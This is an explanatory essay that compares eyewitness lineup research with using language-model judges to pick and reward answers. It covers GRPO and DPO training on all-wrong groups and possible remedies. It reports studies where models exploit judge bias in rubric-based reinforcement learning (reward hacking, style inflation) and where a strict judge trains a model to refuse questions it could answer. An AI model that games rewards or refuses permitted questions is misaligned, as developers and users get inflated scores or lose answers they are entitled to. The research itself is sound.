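Wixted and Mickes estimated the base rate for Houston with a more elaborate model, which uses the numbers of suspect picks and filler picks at each confidence level and the total number of rejections. It implied that 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. When they tested the model on laboratory data with known base rates of 50% and 61%, it gave estimates of 45% and 60%. Those results make the Houston estimate more credible, though it still depends on the lineups having been fair.

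### Evidence before the lineup

If most suspects in a city's lineups are innocent, the police can reduce that share by choosing suspects more carefully. In 2020 the American Psychology-Law Society recommended that police have evidence-based suspicion, meaning specific evidence beyond a hunch that a person may be guilty, before they place that person in a lineup.

Police often put suspects in lineups with little or no evidence against them. *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure* (McCoy and Katzman, 2021) reports that 47% of officers in a 2011 survey would put someone in a lineup on no more than a hunch. (Wixted and Wells cite the same survey but give the figure as "more than one-third".) In a study of lineups in Sacramento, police had no prior evidence against 164 of 348 suspects. A 2013 survey of police departments in large cities found none with a policy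 on how much evidence a lineup requires.

Experts disagree about how much evidence police should need before putting a suspect in a lineup. The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, proposed that police should need a "strong basis" to believe the suspect committed the crime. Reasonable suspicion, the existing standard for stopping someone in the street, would require less evidence. McCoy and Katzman favour the psychologists' standard, which falls between these two and which courts could derive from existing case law. A stricter rule protects more innocent people from the risk of mistaken identification, but it keeps some guilty suspects out of lineups.

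A developer can apply the same idea by requiring some evidence that a set contains a right answer before the judge chooses from it. That evidence might be a passed test for a program, or a document that supports one of the candidates for a factual question. In the example above, reducing the share of all-wrong sets from half to a tenth raises the lenient judge's reliability from 47% to 72%, slightly more than the strict setting achieves without the filter.

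The filter has to use evidence the judge does not already have, and it will remove some sets with right answers. It also has to be strict enough to remove sets without one. In the LiveCodeBench results described earlier, about two in five of the tasks that passed the public tests still had no correct program.

### When everyone agrees

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated when asking more witnesses makes a suspect's guilt less certain. They assumed that half of all suspects are guilty and that a witness at a fair lineup picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that a small share of lineups are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased lineup picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

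Their formula gives these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No lineups biased | 1% of lineups biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59% |

Ten witnesses at a fair lineup would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 tries, because each has a 48% chance of missing him. At a biased lineup, they would all pick the suspect about one time in three. Unanimous agreement is therefore much better evidence of a biased lineup than of guilt. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule in ancient Jewish law under which a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge voted to convict.

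These figures come from assumed rates, and the steep decline depends on the biased lineup being completely uninformative. If witnesses at a biased lineup still picked guilty suspects somewhat more often than innocent ones, enough agreeing witnesses would push the probability back up. The calculation is also no reason to ignore a second or third witness. It mainly shows that even a rare shared fault limits how certain agreement can make us.

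Model judges seem to share faults often. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong ratings from each of the seven collections, 84 in all, and looked at how three LLM judges from different companies had rated the same items. Of the 252 ratings, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. The companies' more expensive models repeated 95%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

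Some of these errors are debatable, since the human raters often disagreed about the same items. That matters less to a developer who has to match the human labels, because a second judge would seldom have revealed a mismatch with them.

Shared errors also limit the value of a second opinion. When the researchers simulated passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the threshold in hindsight. The arrangement mainly saved money. Taking the median verdict of several judges brought no clear improvement.

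When a tenth of sets are all wrong, the answers the lenient judge accepts are right 72% of the time. Suppose a second judge reviews these answers and approves 90% of the right ones. If it also approves 30% of the wrong ones, the answers that pass both judges are right 89% of the time. If it approves 80% of the wrong ones, they are right only 74% of the time. A developer should measure how often the second judge approves the first judge's mistakes, since the second judge's overall accuracy does not determine this rate.

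### What to do after a rejection

Police often keep no record when a witness fails to pick the suspect. Wixted and Wells cite a survey in which US agencies admitted they did not write a report in such cases. This discards evidence that the suspect may be innocent. A developer using a language model to judge answers should likewise log every rejection, with the scores that led to it.

The meaning of a rejection depends on the base rate of candidate sets with no right answer. With the strict judge, if 10% of all sets have no right answer, only 22% of rejected sets have none. The other 78% contain a right answer that the judge missed or doubted, so the best response is to examine the same candidates again with new evidence. If half of all sets have no right answer, 71% of rejected sets have none, and the program probably needs new candidates.

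Generating again with the same model has diminishing returns. If half the questions get all-wrong sets in every round and the rest always get sets that contain a right answer, the strict judge's accepted answers are right 68% of the time in the first round, 51% in the second and 31% in the third. The generator cannot answer a growing share of the questions that remain, and each round gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. A developer should limit the number of rounds and change the generator, its instructions or its source material between them.

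When an answer can be tested, a test can settle doubts that another verdict would not. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) let a judge overrule the most common answer only with evidence. For questions about documents, the program returned the most common answer by default. It switched to the judge's choice only if that choice appeared word for word in the documents and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared, the program could return a newly derived answer that did.

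On 30 questions, the most common answer was right six times, the judge's unrestricted choice three times, and the restricted rule eight times. The restricted rule never replaced a correct most common answer with a wrong one. On 500 school mathematics questions, the program instead used a newly calculated and checked result and was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the most common answer and 56.8% for the judge alone.

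The gains were small, the first test was tiny, and both the generator and the judge were weak models. A candidate answer can also appear in a document without being the correct answer to the question. When the rule finds no evidence for any candidate, it returns the majority answer, which is wrong if all the candidates are wrong. A developer who wants to avoid false acceptances could return nothing in that case.

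When no test exists, or when an error would have serious consequences, the program can pass the question to a human reviewer. Research on feedback suggests withholding the judge's preferred answer and its confidence until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. The reviewer should also be free to conclude that every candidate is wrong.

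## Training a model on choices among wrong answers

When a developer trains a generator on a judge's choices, each mistaken choice can make the generator write more answers like the one chosen. Lineup research has no counterpart to this step. Feedback can make a witness more confident, but a witness's choice does not change how later suspects look.

### How the least bad answer earns a reward

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to one question and a checker or judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then calculates

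advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are the results for four wrong answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from an exact checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score from a judge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
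| Advantage | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +1.67 |

The model learns nothing from the exact checker, because every reward equals the mean. The judge's scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so training strongly reinforces answer 4, which is only the least bad of four wrong answers.

Scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 would produce the same advantages. *RecurSE* (2026), which trains judges this way, notes that only an answer's standing within its group matters, not the range of the scores. An ordinary reward model has no meaningful zero, but the judge here may have correctly scored the answers against an absolute standard, and the algorithm discards that information.

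Dividing by the spread of the scores also magnifies trivial differences. If three wrong answers score 0.10 and the fourth scores 0.11, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias (such as favoring long answers) and random error. When four answers are equally wrong, true quality cancels out, and the advantages come entirely from differences in bias and error.

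A low rate of tied rewards, a common sign of a good training judge, can therefore be misleading. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives tied rewards within a group of answers and treats fewer ties as finer discrimination. But if all the answers in a group are equally wrong, the best judge would give them all the same reward.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, observed the problem in practice. They trained a model to rate pairs of solutions, with a reward of 1 or 0.5 for favouring the right one and −1 or −2 for failing to. In one early batch, 18% of all responses were failures that still received a positive advantage, because −1 is above average in a group made up mostly of −2s. A fixed rule set these rewards from known labels, so the problem can arise even when no judge has scored a response wrongly.

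### How common all-wrong groups are

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with 16 answers per group. All 16 were wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics with four answers per group. In one run, all four were wrong in 55% of groups and all four were correct in another 14.5%, so the model learned nothing from more than two-thirds of the groups.

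Both studies used exact checkers, so these groups were wasted but did no harm. If a developer replaces the checker with a graded judge, these groups become training signals.

### What spreads to other questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested how far a judge's mistakes spread. In 814 training runs, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, but almost nothing carried over to new questions. Judges accepted the wrong answers of the models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 points on new ones.

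The form of the answers did spread. In all eight runs, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions. This is not always harmful. After training with one judge, Llama wrote full sentences on one dataset and correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. But the results suggest that the main danger of rewarding the least bad answer is that the model will learn its style, more than its particular error. The study covers only short factual answers, and a faulty method of proof might spread more easily than a wrong answer about a capital city.

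### Preference pairs with two wrong answers

Developers also train models on pairs of answers labelled "chosen" and "rejected". They often build these pairs by generating N answers and labelling the best one "chosen". This procedure always produces a chosen answer, even if all N are wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse it in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its penalty for each pair is

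−log σ(β × [log(π(C) / π₀(C)) − log(π(R) / π₀(R))]).

π(C) and π(R) are the probabilities that the model now gives the chosen and rejected answers, π₀(C) and π₀(R) are the same probabilities before training, σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69 for every pair. The formula does not depend on whether the chosen answer is right.

The penalty also falls if both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. If both start at 10%, and the preferred answer ends at 5% and the rejected one at 1%, the model has learned the preference and moved 14 points of probability to other answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that these may be answers outside the training data. When both answers in the pair are wrong, making them less likely could help, but the pair doesn't indicate which other answer is correct.

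### The case for keeping them

One wrong answer can be closer to right than another. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is a better attempt than one of length 11. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B only on pairs of wrong answers, and its accuracy on four tasks rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. On the shortest-route task, accuracy rose from 14% to 29% when GPT-4o scored the model's own wrong answers and the researchers kept only the pairs with the widest gaps in score.

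The test sets were small, with about 60 questions or fewer per task. The gains in accuracy had no clear relation to how accurately the pairs had been ranked, so it is unclear what the model learned from them. Pairs with a right answer were more useful overall. On a task about filling in missing facts, they raised accuracy from 56% to as much as 80%, while the best result from pairs of wrong answers was 63%.

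Geng, Ivison and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with preference data that relied on much stronger models. In a related experiment, models got worse when trained to imitate weak answers but improved when trained to prefer those same answers to still weaker ones. The answers were weak on average, but nobody had checked whether each one was wrong, so the study supports keeping pairs of mediocre answers more than it supports keeping pairs in which both answers are wrong.

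### The case against

In the same study, Geng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers that differed only in style, preferring answers with three bold headings to answers with two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Afterwards it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to add headings and went far beyond the number in either example. If a judge prefers the more confident of two wrong proofs, training on its choices could exaggerate confidence in the same way.

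Preferences often rest on something other than correctness. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians voted between two medical answers, and 19.8% of their votes went to an answer they did not rate as safer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that judges often reached the right preference for bad reasons, at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a smaller reward model. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the better structured one, although a human reviewer had found errors in the other.

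Judges are also poor at ranking wrong answers. The methods Yao and colleagues tried had an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The best method, which used GPT-4o's scores and kept only the tenth of answer pairs with the widest score gaps, reached 71%.

Studies disagree about how good the chosen answer has to be. Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025) found that better chosen answers raised a chat score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap within pairs stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Geng and colleagues found that the gap mattered more once the chosen answers were about as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues' figures come from a single chat test, while Geng and colleagues' come from an average over 11 benchmarks. Pan and colleagues also measured quality with a reward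 model, which may favor some of the same answers as the judge scoring the chat test.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a pair of wrong answers only when one is much better than the other in a way that reflects progress on the task, such as passing more tests or getting more steps of a proof right. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to read text from images, similarly treats pairs of poor answers as noise but those with a large difference in quality as a useful signal.

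### Four remedies and what they cost

The table shows four remedies applied to the wrong answers that the judge scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The last two rows include a fifth response in the group. The threshold row omits the division by the spread.

| | Scored 0.1 | Scored 0.2 (both) | Scored 0.5 | Added response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −1.00 | −0.33 | +1.67 | – |
| Drop the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
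| Compare with a threshold of 0.6 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 | – |
| Add "I don't know", worth 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.60 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Add a correct answer, worth 1 | −0.91 | −0.61 | +0.30 | +1.83 |

**Dropping all-wrong groups.** DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples new questions to replace them. With an exact checker, the discarded groups provide no training signal anyway, but replacing them requires generating more answers. With a graded judge, the developer first needs a reliable way to tell that every answer in a group is wrong.

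The larger loss is of hard problems, because the model trains only on questions it already solves sometimes. Larger groups make some of the hard problems usable. A problem the model solves 2% of the time yields at least one right answer in 8% of groups of four, 28% of groups of 16 and 73% of groups of 64. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, doubling the group size from four to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%.

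With an exact checker, the developer can instead use groups of all-wrong answers to train the model away from its errors. Nie and colleagues gave every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group contained. Accuracy rose from 25.5% before training to 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. Training barely increased the share of problems the model could solve in 100 attempts, so the gain came mostly from learning to produce solutions it could already find.

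Feng and colleagues penalize wrong answers more when the model was more confident in them. Their method beat ordinary GRPO, mainly on the hardest problems. It still normalizes the penalties within the group, so in an all-wrong group it reinforces the wrong answers the model was least confident in. This encourages the model to explore and does not depend on a judge's preferences.

**An absolute threshold.** Garg and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed threshold whenever the mean is lower. No answer below the threshold can then get a positive advantage. (Subtracting the threshold from every score and then applying the usual formula would change nothing, because the mean would fall by the same amount.)

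Models trained with this method to judge code did slightly better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO (61.7% average accuracy against 60.2%), but slightly worse on code (65.5% against 67.1%). They also learned hard coding problems more slowly. The method depends on a threshold that separates right from wrong answers. If the developer set it at 0.4 in the table's example, the answer scored 0.5 would again earn a reward.

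**Rewarding abstention.** Yue and Vance gave a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". With an exact checker, in a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and the abstention gets +1.73, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. In the table, a lenient judge also gives a wrong answer 0.5, so training reinforces that answer as much as the abstention.

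A strict judge can instead teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. One training set contained 12 correct answers from Llama about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the judge rejected 11 of them. The trained model then refused questions about 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused questions right. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges caused it too, because the judges made the same mistake. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by type of question before training, and the model's refusals by type afterwards.

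They also trained models without a judge by sampling 32 answers to each question in advance. If at least 20 agreed, the model was rewarded for giving that answer. Otherwise, it was rewarded only for abstaining. On average, this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and the models declined to answer only about a tenth of the questions about capitals. It worked less well where a model was often confidently wrong, so the cutoff needs to be checked on labelled questions.

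Even with a perfect checker, training teaches the model to give up on some problems it might have learned to solve. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, the model earns an average of 0.1 for trying and 0.5 for abstaining. A smaller reward for abstaining would make it give up on fewer such problems but allow more guessing.

**Adding known correct answers.** Adding a correct answer to a graded group gives the model something to move towards, but training can still reinforce a wrong answer. In the table, the wrong answer with a score of 0.5 still gets a positive advantage because the new mean is 0.4. Scoring every wrong answer 0 would fix this.

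In preference training, Pan and colleagues paired fixed, high-quality answers with the model's own current ones. They showed mathematically that this is close to simply imitating the good answers, and the two methods gave similar results on two datasets. The quality of those answers then roughly limits how far the model can improve. Someone also has to supply them, and they are hardest to find for questions on which every attempt fails. Reusing the model's own earlier successes takes less effort, but it brought no gain when Nie and colleagues added it to their +1 and −1 rewards, and it is impossible for problems the model has never solved.
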